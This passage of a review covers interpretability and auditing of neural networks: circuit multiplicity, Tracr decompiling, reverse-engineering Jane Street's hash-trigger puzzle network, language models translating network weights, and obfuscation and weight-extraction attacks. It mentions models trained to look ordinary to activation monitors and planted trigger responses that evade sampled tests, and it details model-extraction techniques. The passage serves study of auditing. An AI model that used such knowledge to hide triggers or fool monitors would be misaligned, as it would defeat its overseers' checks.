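The researchers also tested ordinary trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They used each explanation method to infer whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods that use only the neighbourhood of the input, such as the gradient (the output's rate of change), sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, every method was close to random guessing.

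Later work has looked for attributions with guarantees. *Sum-of-Parts (2023)* proves that scores for single features can fail even on very simple functions whose features interact, and that scores for groups of features can succeed.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct approach of changing the feature many times and observing the output. They calculate that, for ten pixels, roughly 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of models whose output changes by over 1% when the pixels change by 5%, with no false alarms. This calculation relies on a known limit to how fast the output can change. If someone may have tampered with the model, the investigator would have to derive that limit from the weights, because the tests could otherwise miss a sharp spike between the tested values.

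### Many circuits for one behaviour

Researchers have since moved much of their attention from single units to circuits, the parts of a network that together carry out a task. A circuit explanation has to match the network's internal steps as well as its outputs. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether these requirements leave only one candidate explanation, using networks small enough to search exhaustively.

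One of their networks had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several algorithms compute XOR, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". The researchers tested every part of the network on its own and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each unit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. They also started with two algorithms and searched for places in the network that could be carrying them out. They found 159 places that passed every intervention test, with at least one for each algorithm.

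The median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the hidden layers grew from two units to five. No network had exactly one explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates.

These counts overstate the practical disagreement because they include the same algorithm in different units as a separate explanation. The networks were also tiny, but *Many Circuits, One Mechanism (2026)* reports that different circuits can perform the same function in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. However, *Explanation Multiplicity (2026)* found that the alternative circuits it compared were not functionally interchangeable.

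A more extreme problem arises from how researchers match an algorithm to a network. They use an alignment map to translate the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. To test the match, they replace one variable's value with its value from another input and check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the map between them can be arbitrarily complicated. One assumption is that different inputs produce different hidden states, which lets a sufficiently flexible map identify each input and compute the algorithm's steps itself. In their experiments, untrained language models scored 100% on the intervention test for the indirect-object task, even though such models cannot perform the task.

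Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear maps, which assumes that the network stores its variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation (2025)* reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable in another form. This is reassuring about ordinarily trained models, but weak evidence about a network whose weights someone set deliberately. Sutter and colleagues found that the map needed for a perfect score became simpler as training progressed. The map's complexity is therefore informative, although they know of no principled way to weigh it against accuracy.

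### Testing an explanation by intervention

Examining a network's internals can settle questions that its outputs cannot. He and colleagues built two networks, one with four units that feed into one another and one that is a simple chain passing a signal in one direction. Both have exactly the same input-output relation at the moment they respond, so no number of input-output trials can tell them apart. But recording one interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials.

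The usual way to test a circuit explanation is to change the component it names and check whether the output changes as predicted. This catches explanations that name irrelevant parts. It would also expose the altered pictures in Inception-V1, because removing a unit whose picture shows the Mona Lisa would impair recognition of whatever the unit really detects.

However, a change in the output does not establish what the component does. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave a small language model questions about capital cities with two possible answers. Setting 12 selected units to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random units had almost no effect. Replacing the selected units' activations with those from questions about other capitals did not change the preference. The units supplied a nearly constant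 signal that the model needed for any answer, but from the zeroing result alone, many researchers would conclude that they held information about the capital.

Yavuz then used questions that take two steps to answer, such as going from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then to the villain, Scar. Copying the activations of 12 units from a question about the hero made the model prefer "Simba" to "Scar". Across three models, the same procedure switched the preference to the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while copying random units never did. In 17 of those 28 cases, two groups with no units in common could each cause the switch alone. Finding one group that causes the switch therefore doesn't prove that the answer depends only on that group.

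An intervention can also have too small an effect, making a component seem unimportant when it matters a great deal in normal operation. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that when researchers remove an attention head, later parts of the model can partly make up for the loss.

Some claims about a model can be tested even if its behavior has no unique explanation. For example, the claim that some group of at most three heads is enough to carry the answer remains true however many such groups exist. He and colleagues tested 223 claims of this form on seven language models and confirmed 220, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each. Showing that no smaller group is enough takes more interventions, because every alternative must be ruled out. For pairs of heads, this took between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions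 per model. All these results concern prompts drawn from a chosen set, so they do not show what the same heads do when a trigger appears.

### Prediction and agreement between methods

An investigator can also test an explanation by using it to predict the model's outputs on inputs that weren't used to produce it. SHAP mostly failed a test of this kind in Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments. Méloux and colleagues consider the view that an explanation is good enough if it predicts behaviour and allows people to control it, even if others fit equally well. That is enough for many engineering purposes, but prediction on ordinary inputs is a weak test when someone may have disguised the model. For example, the explanation "this network always outputs 0" would pass almost any such test on Jane Street's puzzle network.

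Requiring unrelated methods to agree can expose errors specific to one of them. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation together with real images that strongly activate the unit. In the altered Inception-V1, those images would contradict the visualisations. But Geirhos and colleagues also cite later work in which researchers manipulated this second kind of evidence.

Agreement between explanation methods is little evidence that they are correct if they share a weakness. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both give a score of 0.3 to the two loan models because both methods satisfy the completeness axiom. Researchers have also trained models whose activations look ordinary to a monitor, so two methods that rely on those activations could agree and both be wrong. A check that changes the input and measures the output does not have this particular weakness.

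## Programs written into weights, and how they were read back

Méloux and colleagues found hundreds of consistent explanations for a tiny network that computes XOR, and had no record to show which was right. For a compiled network, the original program is that record, so researchers can use compiled networks to test their tools. If a tool misdescribes a network whose program they know, they have little reason to trust it on any other network.

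### From a program to a transformer

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presented a compiler that turns a program into the weights of a standard transformer, leaving out only layer normalisation, a step that rescales the residual stream in most transformers. The programs are written in RASP, a small language that other researchers designed in 2021 to describe what transformers can compute.

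RASP has two kinds of instruction. An elementwise instruction works on each position of the input separately, for example by multiplying every number by 3. A select-aggregate instruction moves information between positions. For each position, it selects which positions to read from and averages their values. Elementwise instructions correspond roughly to feedforward layers, and select-aggregate instructions to attention heads.

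The paper's main example computes what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter "x". It needs two variables:

*is_x* = 1 if the token is "x", otherwise 0

*frac* = average of *is_x* over this position and all earlier ones

For the input x, a, c, x, the values of *is_x* are 1, 0, 0, 1 and those of *frac* are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

Tracr first draws a graph of the program, with one node for each instruction, and works out which values each instruction could produce. This set is finite because the vocabulary and input length are limited. Tracr then builds each node separately from a library of hand-made parts. An elementwise instruction becomes part of a feedforward layer, which acts as a lookup table for categories and a piecewise linear function for numbers. A select-aggregate instruction becomes an attention head. The selection rule determines the product of the head's query and key matrices,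 and the averaging determines the product of its value and output matrices. Tracr then assigns the parts to layers so that each comes after the parts whose results it needs. It gives every variable its own coordinates in the residual stream and finally writes out the weights.

The residual stream of the network for the "x" program has 14 coordinates. Twelve hold the input, one holds *is_x* and one holds *frac*. A feedforward layer computes *is_x*, and the next attention layer averages it. The network also has an attention layer at the start and a feedforward layer at the end that do nothing, because the architecture always alternates attention and feedforward layers.

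Anyone who records the activations of this network can read both variables directly. In trained networks, however, variables overlap. Lindner and colleagues made their networks somewhat more realistic by training one extra matrix that compresses the residual stream into fewer coordinates, while keeping other weights fixed. Compression removed unnecessary variables and made the less important ones overlap. Sun and Toneva used a later method that converts Tracr's networks into transformers whose weights are distributed like those of trained transformers.

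### Translating the weights back into code

Because Tracr works automatically, it can supply as many pairs of programs and weights as are needed to train a model. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, generated about 533,000 random RASP programs of 5 to 12 lines, compiled them, and trained a second transformer to translate the weights back into code. They modelled the decompiler on Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text system. It takes in each weight matrix as one long vector, labelled with the matrix's position and role, and writes the program one piece at a time. This is static analysis, because the decompiler never runs the network.

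The decompiler exactly reproduced 26% of 1,000 new programs. Its output was valid code in 91% of cases and computed the same function as the original program in 73%. The 73% is higher than the 26% because different programs can compute the same function. In one test, the decompiler's code turned negative numbers into zero where the original took the absolute value. These operations differ only on negative numbers, and the variable was a count, so it could never be negative.

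The 73% figure may overstate how well the decompiler would work on unfamiliar functions. In a sample of 10,000 generated programs, about 60% gave the same outputs as another program in the dataset on 1,000 inputs, although only about 5% were line-by-line duplicates. Many of the test programs therefore probably computed functions that also appeared in the training data.

Thurnherr and Riesen describe several obstacles to practical use. Their decompiler has about a thousand times as many parameters as the networks it can translate. Tracr's weights are mostly zero and follow regular patterns, unlike trained weights. Even a correct translation of at most 12 lines can take a person several minutes to understand.

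### An equality test made of ReLU units

Solvers of the Jane Street puzzle had a compiled network but no decompiler trained on thousands of similar networks. On the puzzle page, Jane Street suggested starting with the last two layers, which compare the 16-byte number *v* computed from the text with a fixed target *x*.

For one byte, write *d* = *v* − *x*. The formula for the test then becomes

ReLU(*d* − 1) − 2 ReLU(*d*) + ReLU(*d* + 1)

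If *d* is −1 or less, none of the three ReLUs receives a positive number, so the result is 0. If *d* is 0, only the last one does, and the result is 1. If *d* is 1 or more, all three simply pass on what they receive, and the result is (*d* − 1) − 2*d* + (*d* + 1) = 0. The table shows the values around the target:

| *d* | ReLU(*d* − 1) | −2 ReLU(*d*) | ReLU(*d* + 1) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
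| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −4 | 3 | 0 |

The test is exact only for whole numbers. At *d* = 0.5 the sum is −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, which would count as half a match.

Each byte needs three units, so sixteen bytes need 48. *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* (2026), an independent solution, gives the first byte of the target as 199. The three units for that byte have biases of −200, −199 and −198, so anyone who opens the file can read the target from the biases without running the network. The test needs all three units, although the write-up calls the three copies a redundancy. Without the unit whose bias is −200, the sum would be 1 − *d* for every *d* above 0, and wrong bytes would no longer all give 0.

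The last unit has a bias of −15, so *k* matching bytes give a total of *k* − 15. A final ReLU turns every negative total into 0, so the output is 0 for anything from zero to fifteen matches.

This design also defeats the usual way of searching for an input that produces a chosen output. That method calculates how a small change in the input would move the output, changes the input in the better direction, and repeats. Here the output is flat almost everywhere, so the calculation gives no direction. Jane Street chose the design to make solvers work out what the network was doing.

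### Simplifying two million units

Alex, the student whose solution Jane Street describes, first looked for small, legible circuits by tracing connections between units, and found none after hours of work. He then tried to find the input with a solver. Most of a ReLU network consists of linear equations, which solvers handle well. For each ReLU, he added a whole-number variable recording whether the sum going into it was negative, so that a solver could treat the whole network as one integer linear program. However, each added variable can double the number of cases the solver has to consider, and the network had about 2 million units.

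He therefore looked for units he could remove without changing the output. In about 1,500 of the layers, 80% of the units only passed a value on. Every weight and input in the network is a whole number, so a unit with a single incoming connection of weight 1 has the same value as the unit before it, and he could merge the two. If all of a unit's incoming weights are positive, its sum is never negative and the ReLU does nothing, so he could connect its inputs directly to the next layer. He could also merge two units in the same layer with exactly the same inputs. He sorted the units by their incoming weights and found only a few types, including one that brought forward a value from two layers earlier.

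Applying these rules repeatedly reduced the network to 75,000 units. The rules simplify the network without changing its function, and the same kind of change can also disguise a copied model. But the solver still ran without finishing.

Alex then calculated limits on each unit's value, which were often very tight, with many units restricted to 0 or 1. This let him switch to a SAT solver, which works with true-or-false variables. He needed a variable for each possible value of each unit, 200,000 in all. The solver reduced these to 20,000 over a day, then stalled.

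This work was correct, and his smaller network was equivalent to the original. But each rule removed only the parts that had no effect on the result, and very little could be removed from the calculation that remained.

### Finding MD5 by running the network

The 32 repeats in the layer widths pointed to a hash function but not to a particular one. Alex asked ChatGPT which common hash functions use 32 blocks, and found that nearly all of them do. He identified the function by comparing the network's activations with known hashes.

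This test needs very few texts. MD5 produces 128 bits, so an unrelated function would match it on a given text by chance about once in 2¹²⁸ (3.4 × 10³⁸) tries. One full match therefore gave Alex excellent evidence that the network computed MD5 for texts of that kind. It didn't prove that the network did so for every text, and the network failed on texts of 32 characters or more, where the stored length is wrong.

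Knowing the name of the function made the inside of the network much easier to read. According to Zaikin (2022), in *Inverting Cryptographic Hash Functions via Cube-and-Conquer*, MD5 has 64 steps, in four rounds of 16. It keeps four numbers of 32 bits each, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and cuts the text, padded to 64 bytes, into sixteen more. Each step updates one of the four:

new *a* = *b* + ((*a* + *F*(*b*, *c*, *d*) + *m* + *t*) rotated left by *s* bits)

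Here *m* is one of the sixteen pieces of text, *t* is a constant, and the additions keep only the lowest 32 bits. *F* is a simple logical function that changes from round to round. In the first round, it takes each bit from *c* where *b* has a 1 and from *d* where *b* has a 0.

ReLU units can carry out such logic exactly. If *p* and *q* are bits, then

*p* AND *q* = ReLU(*p* + *q* − 1)

*p* XOR *q* = *p* + *q* − 2 ReLU(*p* + *q* − 1)

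Rotating a number only changes which units its bits go to. Addition is the harder part because a carry from the lowest bit can affect all the others, and Jane Street's designers needed about 20 layers for it. This helps explain why a function that fits on a page of ordinary code took up 2,721 layers and 1.1 gigabytes.

Alex had Gemini, Google's language model, write an ordinary MD5 program. He recorded the values of its variables for a given text and searched each of the network's 32 blocks for units with the same values. Some groups of units matched the variables bit for bit, and others held intermediate results. This let him label most of the structure he had not understood a few days earlier.

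The labels also let Alex trace the bug in the network's handling of text length. A later layer was supposed to split the length into eight bits, but it received 384 instead of a number no larger than 255. It set the units for 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 to 1, which accounts for 254, and set the unit for 1 to 130. The total was still 384, but 130 is not a valid bit. The bad values entered only a few blocks of the calculation, so Alex could write a modified MD5 that matched the network even when the bug occurred.

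### Why knowing the function was not enough

Alex now faced preimage resistance, the property of a hash function that makes it infeasible to find any input that produces a given output *y*. Alex could read *y* from the biases and knew every detail of the function, but the security of MD5 never depended on keeping the function secret, and its inventor published it in 1992.

Someone who knows the text can undo each of the steps above by subtraction, starting from the last. With only the hash, they would have to work out all sixteen pieces of the text at the same time. Each piece is used once in every round, so a value that makes one step come out right also changes three others. By the end, every bit of the text has affected the whole hash.

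In 2007, researchers used a SAT solver to invert a version of MD5 with only the first 26 of its 64 steps, and in 2012 others inverted a 28-step version for a single hash. Zaikin split the problem into many smaller ones and inverted the 28-step version for four hashes on a personal computer, but did not get further. A theoretical attack on the full function exists, but it would take far too much computing to carry out. Alex's solver had to invert all 64 steps, so once he knew the function was MD5, he had a good explanation for the solver's failure and could stop trying to improve it.

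MD5's well-known weakness does not help solve the puzzle. Since 2005, people have been able to construct two inputs with the same MD5 hash, but only by choosing both inputs freely, and the puzzle fixes the hash in advance.

That left guessing, and the cost of guessing depends on how many texts have to be tried. Suppose a computer can try a million texts a second:

| What the computer tries | Number of texts | Time |
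|---|---|---|
| Pairs from a list of 10,000 words | 10⁸ | under 2 minutes |
| Pairs from a list of 100,000 words | 10¹⁰ | under 3 hours |
| As many texts as there are hashes | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 10²⁵ years |

The trigger was "bitter lesson", the title of an essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. The shorter list failed because it was missing at least one of the two words. Jane Street had hinted at the form of the answer, and its sample input, "vegetable dog", was also two lower-case words. The dictionary search succeeded because the trigger was predictable, and it did not make MD5 any easier to reverse.

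An almost correct input does not help in such a search. *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* reports the total before the final ReLU, which shows how many bytes of the hash matched. "Bitter Lesson", correct except for its capitals, scored −15, the same as "hello world", because no bytes matched.

Alex's understanding still helped him, because it gave him the exact hash to look for and let him test each guess with an ordinary MD5 program, which is far faster than running the network. The independent write-up claims to have solved the puzzle in about 1.2 seconds by reading the hash and trying phrases from Sutton's essay, the first of which was right. It gives no reason for starting with that essay, so the time is a poor guide to how long the puzzle would take someone who did not already suspect the answer. Its claim that the other 2,719 layers were never needed is also misleading,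 because a solver who skips them has to learn in some other way that they compute MD5.

### A Breakout player written by a language model

Until recently, people compiled networks by hand or with tools like Tracr. In 2026, researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship language model, could write the weights of a small game-playing network in a single reply, without running any code. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues repeated the experiments at the Alan Turing Institute and then tried to turn one of the networks back into a program (*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, 2026).

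The network plays a miniature version of Breakout, in which the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball into bricks and knock them out. It takes a 10 × 10 board as input and has two hidden layers of 32 units. Astra's three networks scored 514, 550 and 307 on average. The MIT researchers had trained a network of the same shape by trial and error and reported a score of 25, but Goworek and colleagues suspect that it would have scored much higher with better training settings.

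Astra did not seem to be copying a network it had seen before. When Goworek and colleagues asked for networks that play on a mirrored or upside-down board, the new networks averaged 515. The network written for the normal board scored 0.5 and 0.0 on those boards.

Goworek and colleagues gave the Breakout network to two language models, Astra itself and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and asked each to write an equivalent Python program. Both models had the weights, the rules of the game and its source code. They could do calculations on the weights but were instructed not to run the network or any of its layers, or to simulate the game. Opus 5.5 took about six minutes and Astra about four.

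Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Over 1,000 games, they averaged 502.9 points, as did the network. The two models also produced the same explanation of how the network works. In the first layer, two units register the ball's direction and four compute the column where it will come down, accounting for bounces off the walls. The second layer then moves the paddle to that column, and the network ignores the bricks.

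In a second test, Goworek and colleagues left out the rules and any mention of Breakout, but both models again produced programs that matched the network's outputs in every board situation. Both inferred the 10 × 10 grid from the weights, and Opus 5.5 also identified the ball and the paddle. The models correctly translated three other networks as well, including two that played very badly, and reproduced their mistakes. A reader who assumed that a Breakout network plays Breakout well would have described those two wrongly.

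There are some reasons for caution. Goworek and colleagues did the work in three days, mostly with code written by the same families of models they were testing, and nobody had independently reviewed that code. They told the models not to run the network but did not technically prevent it, although another model later checked and found no breach. Astra was also reading its own design, but Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were not. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, could not write a good Breakout network itself but translated Astra's without an error.

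### Why trained networks are harder to read back

Astra's network was unusually easy to translate. It has 20,486 weights, of which only 815 are not zero, and uses only 6 of the 32 units in its first layer. Goworek and colleagues compared the two networks that played well with a trained one:

| | Astra's network | Opus 5.5's network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights that are not zero | 4% | 6% | nearly all |
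| Median size of those weights | 10 | 30 | 0.08 |
| Largest weight | 1,000 | 108 | below 9 |

With so few connections, a reader can follow every path from the board to the move. The large weights in Astra's network also help, because they push the units that decide the move fully on or fully off, so each unit can be written as a single yes-or-no condition in Python. The corresponding units in Opus 5.5's network have weights of only 3 or −3 and can take values between on and off. The translations of that network are exact for boards that can occur in a game, but not for impossible boards.

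A trained network offers neither advantage. Its behaviour depends on thousands of small weights at once, and dropping the smallest ones changes the result a little each time. There may also be no short program to find. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a network that recognises handwritten digits, a task for which nobody knows a simple set of rules. Astra's networks got about 50% right, compared with 82% for matching each image to the average image of each digit and 97% for a trained network of the same size. The networks that language models have translated well were all written by language models, for games that can be played with a few rules. Language models have had much weaker results with the weights of trained networks.

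Some trained networks contain short programs. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2-style transformers on simple tasks such as sorting, copying and checking brackets, then translated them into a version of RASP. They first rewrote each network as a program, which is exact if layer normalisation can be replaced by a fixed linear step. This program can be enormous because it has a line for every route that information can take through the network. They then ran the network, removed the lines that had little effect on its answers, and replaced complicated operations with simple ones where they could.

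One of their tasks was to find the most frequent character in a text. A one-layer model became a program of 56 lines, and a four-layer model became one of 16,201,616 lines. Pruning reduced both programs to three lines. An attention head averages over all the tokens so far, which gives each character's share of the text, and the character with the largest share gets the highest score. Tracr builds a head that does the same job for the letter "x", but this head was produced by training. The program for brackets nested up to four deep counts the opening and closing brackets and allows the text to end only when the counts are equal.

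The translation's success depended largely on how well a model handled inputs longer than those it had trained on. Huang and colleagues trained models on inputs of fewer than 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. Models handled the longer inputs on eight of the eleven sorting, copying and counting tasks, and the method translated models for all eight. Models also handled longer inputs on 14 formal languages, such as those with nested brackets, but the method succeeded for only nine of these. It failed for every model that could not handle longer inputs. Those models may use many special cases that no short program can express, but the method can also miss a short program that exists, for example when layer normalisation cannot be simplified.

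The standard of success was also lower than for Breakout. Huang and colleagues accepted a program if it matched the network's answers on at least 90% of randomly chosen inputs. This threshold is sensible for finding the main algorithm in an honestly trained model, but if someone had planted a response to one rare input, a program could omit that response and still match the network on every sampled input.

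## What running a locked or encrypted model reveals

Thurnherr and Riesen's decompiler and the language models that translated the Breakout network all started from a network's weights. A company that treats its model as a trade secret tries to withhold the weights, but whoever runs or uses the model can still observe the weights in memory, the timing of each step or just the answers. How much they can observe depends mainly on who can decrypt the weights and the data.

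### Who holds the key

An app maker can encrypt or scramble the model file it ships to phones. The app must undo this before running the model, so the phone also holds the key, or code that does the same job. This slows the app very little, because it can decrypt the weights once when it loads the model. The protection stops people who only unpack the file, but not people who observe the app while it runs.

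Secure hardware keeps the key inside a chip. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected part of a processor that decrypts code and data only internally, so even the computer's owner cannot read them. The chip can also sign a statement of which software it has loaded, which is useful to auditors. The calculations use ordinary decrypted numbers and need not be much slower than usual. The owner can still time the calculations and, in many designs, see which memory addresses the chip uses. A technique called oblivious RAM hides the addresses, but Ahmadi, Alrahis and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroUnlock*, put the resulting delay at about ten times the normal one.

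Homomorphic encryption lets a host calculate with numbers it cannot read. For example, a user might encrypt the inputs 3 and 2 and send them to a host whose unit has weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −1. The host applies the weights and bias to the encrypted inputs and gets an encrypted 3, which only the user can decrypt. Additions and multiplications work this way, but a ReLU depends on whether its input is negative, which the host cannot see. Designers either replace the ReLU with a polynomial that approximates it or add a slow procedure for comparing encrypted numbers. Homomorphic encryption is usually by far the slowest of these protections, and it often takes thousands of times as long as ordinary computation.

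Secure multi-party computation splits each secret number into shares and gives them to different computers. For example, 3 could become 10 and −7. To multiply it by 2, each computer doubles its own share, and the results, 20 and −14, add up to 6. Real systems use large random numbers and arithmetic that wraps around, so that one share alone reveals nothing. If the weights are secret too, the computers must exchange messages even to multiply two numbers, and many more to compute a ReLU. PermLLM (2024) reports that earlier systems needed several minutes to generate one token, and that its own system, which uses shuffling to speed up the nonlinear steps, needs about three seconds.

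| Protection | Who can decrypt | What the host sees | What the user sees | What an outside auditor sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted file on a phone | The app | The phone is the host, so the same as the user | Answers, and the weights with some effort | The same as the user |
| Secure hardware | The chip | Timing and often memory addresses | Answers | Answers, and a signed statement of the software |
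| Homomorphic encryption | The user | Its own weights, but not the inputs or answers | Answers | Answers to the auditor's own inputs, and the weights if the host shares them |
| Multi-party computation | Nobody alone | One set of shares | Answers | Answers to the auditor's own inputs |

The table describes the usual arrangements. Homomorphic encryption can also protect the weights. Multi-party computation stops keeping data secret if the computers pool their shares. An auditor who can only use a protected model as a customer would has black-box access, however strong the encryption is.

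### Recording a phone model while it runs

Zhou and colleagues built a tool that recovered nearly all the hidden weights of models in Android apps, and they tested it against three disguises. The first renames each operation in the model file, so that "conv2d", the standard name for an image-processing layer, might become "wripyx". The second moves the weights out of the model file and into the app's compiled code. The third adds extra layers that don't affect the final answer. Someone who opens a file disguised in all three ways finds no weights and a list of meaningless names, some of which belong to the extra layers.

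The app, however, uses those same names to find the code for each operation. The tool follows the name "wripyx" to its code and attaches a recording function where that code loads its weights. It then alters each operation to find those that make no difference to the result, and removes them. It identifies the remaining operations by comparing their inputs, outputs and weights. It classified about 99.9% of operations correctly.

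Other disguises are weaker. Fake connections between layers never affect the calculation, so an attacker can find them by removing connections one at a time and checking whether the model still works. On one commercial platform, a model computes correctly only if it receives a secret extra input. The app has to supply that input, so an attacker can find it by unpacking the app.

Zhou and colleagues' own defence, DynaMO, never restores the original weights. It selects pairs of operations at random, changes the weights of the first, and makes a compensating change in the second. For example, it could multiply one layer's results by 5 and divide by 5 further on. Everything in between stays altered, so a recording tool collects altered numbers. Zhou and colleagues report a large gain in protection with almost no slowdown, but only from their own tests.

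DynaMO's changes protect the original weights better than they protect the model. Because the changes preserve the model's function, the app still computes the right answers, and someone who copies the whole chain of operations with the altered weights has a working copy.

### Inferring the architecture from hardware traces

A person who controls the computer but cannot read the weights can still record how the hardware behaves. Layers differ in how long they run and how they use memory. An earlier attack, DeepSniffer, trained a model to infer a network's sequence of layers from traces of this behavior. Adding random noise to the traces raised the attack's error rate only from 0.08 to 0.16.

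A tool called NeurObfuscator does better by changing the network itself. It can split a layer in two, add a layer whose weights are all zero beside an existing one, or insert a layer that passes its input on unchanged. These changes alter the traces without altering the network's answers. The tool searches for the combination that causes the most errors in a trace attack. For ResNet-18, an image classifier, it raised the attack's error rate to about three mistakes per real layer, while adding about 5% to the running time.

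Ahmadi and colleagues designed NeuroUnlock to recover the original layers of networks disguised by NeurObfuscator. They first recorded traces of 5,000 random networks and trained a model to predict a network's list of layers from its trace. They then disguised another 2,000 networks with NeurObfuscator and trained a second model, of the type used to translate human languages, to convert the disguised lists back into the originals. The method works because NeurObfuscator's changes follow patterns that a model can learn.

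NeuroUnlock cut the error rate by an average of 52% across 200 disguised networks. The paper describes this as recovering their architectures, although almost half the errors remained. The results were still useful to an attacker. A new network with a recovered architecture, trained on public data, was only 1.4% less accurate than the original. Inputs designed to fool the recovered networks also fooled the originals much more often than inputs designed from the disguised architectures did.

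The attack requires administrator access to the graphics processor and a copy of the obfuscation tool. The researchers also assumed that the attacker gets the size of every layer right. As a defence, they proposed ReDLock, which chooses the number and type of changes at random, leaving less of a pattern to learn. NeuroUnlock's errors were 2.16 times as high against ReDLock.

NeuroUnlock recovers a network's architecture but not its weights. Most methods for extracting weights from a model's outputs assume that the attacker already knows the architecture, so recovering it also helps an attacker who wants the weights.

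### Extracting weights from answers

All the protections in the table still let the user see the model's answers. Cryptographers usually judge a secure protocol against an ideal in which a trusted party collects everyone's secrets and returns only the result. Even that ideal does not protect the weights if the results reveal them. For this reason, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov warned in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) that "secure inference" may not be so secure.

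The two-unit network from earlier is small enough to extract by hand:

*y* = 2·ReLU(3*x* − 6) − ReLU(*x* + 1)

Suppose an outsider knows that the network has one layer of two ReLU units but none of its weights. A graph of the output consists of straight lines that meet at kinks, because each unit is linear except where it switches on or off. The outsider tries six inputs:

| *x* | −3 | −2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
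|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *y* | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 2 | 7 |

The first two points lie on the line *y* = 0, the middle two on *y* = −*x* − 1, and the last two on *y* = 5*x* − 13. Neighboring lines meet at *x* = −1 and *x* = 2, so the units switch there. Testing a few more inputs would confirm that each pair of points lies on one straight piece.

The slope changes by −1 at the first kink, from 0 to −1, and by +6 at the second, from −1 to 5. For a unit *a*·ReLU(*wx* + *b*), the change is always *a*|*w*|. Rescaling a unit does not change the function, so the outsider cannot separate *a* from |*w*| and can set |*w*| to 1. The outgoing weights are then −1 and 6, and the positions of the kinks give the biases. If a network has many inputs, the outsider measures how the slope changes in each input direction, and the ratios between these changes are the ratios between the unit's incoming weights.

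The remaining problem is the sign. The unit at *x* = 2 could be ReLU(*x* − 2), which is active on the right of the kink, or ReLU(2 − *x*), which is active on the left. Multiplied by 6, both change the slope by +6. They differ only by the straight line 6*x* − 12, which has no kink. Two units allow four combinations, and each predicts a different slope for inputs below −1:

| Unit at 2 is active on the | Unit at −1 is active on the | Slope below −1 |
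|---|---|---|
| right | right | 0 |
| left | right | −6 |
| right | left | 1 |
| left | left | −5 |

The measured slope is 0, so both units are active on the right. The recovered network is *y* = 6·ReLU(*x* − 2) − ReLU(*x* + 1), which matches the original at every *x*. The owner's file contains a 3 and a −6, but no one could learn this from experiments on the outputs.

An outsider who can choose each input can search directly for the kinks in the network's output. The task is much harder with only a given list of inputs and outputs. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) cites a 1993 proof that even deciding whether some three-unit network fits such a list can be infeasible when the number of inputs is large.

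### Settling the signs in a deep network

In a deeper network, the outsider recovers the first layer, calculates its activations, and repeats the process on the remaining layers, using those activations as inputs. Each unit's sign must be correct, because a wrong sign produces wrong activations for every later layer. But the outsider can't use the simple slope test from the two-unit example to find the signs, because the later layers are still unknown.

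When simpler methods failed, Carlini and his two co-authors tried every combination of signs. They extracted a network with 100,000 parameters (weights and biases) in under an hour, using about 3 million queries, but nearly all of those parameters were in the first layer. A layer with 256 units has 2²⁵⁶ sign combinations, about 10⁷⁷, which is too many for any computer to try.

Canales-Martínez and colleagues avoid the search with a method they call the neuron wiggle. They start at a unit's kink and change the input slightly in one direction and then the other. The unit's change reaches the output only on the side where the unit is active, because the ReLU blocks it on the other side. In the two-unit network, moving from *x* = 2 to 2.1 changes the output by 0.5, while moving to 1.9 changes it by only 0.1, so the unit is active on the right. Other units can reverse this result, so the researchers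 choose directions that affect the target unit most and combine the evidence from about 200 kinks.

They tested their methods on an image classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 units and about 1.2 million weights. Finding all 2,048 signs took 30 minutes on a 256-core computer, or 32 according to the body of the paper. The experiment recovered only the signs and assumed that the attacker already had the weights up to sign, though people often cite it as the extraction of a network with 1.2 million parameters.

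*Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier methods could rarely recover any weights beyond the third hidden layer. On a network with eight hidden layers of 16 units, the best previous method recovered the weights of 6 units in the fourth layer and none in the eighth. It ran for 36 hours on each layer and was given all the earlier layers.

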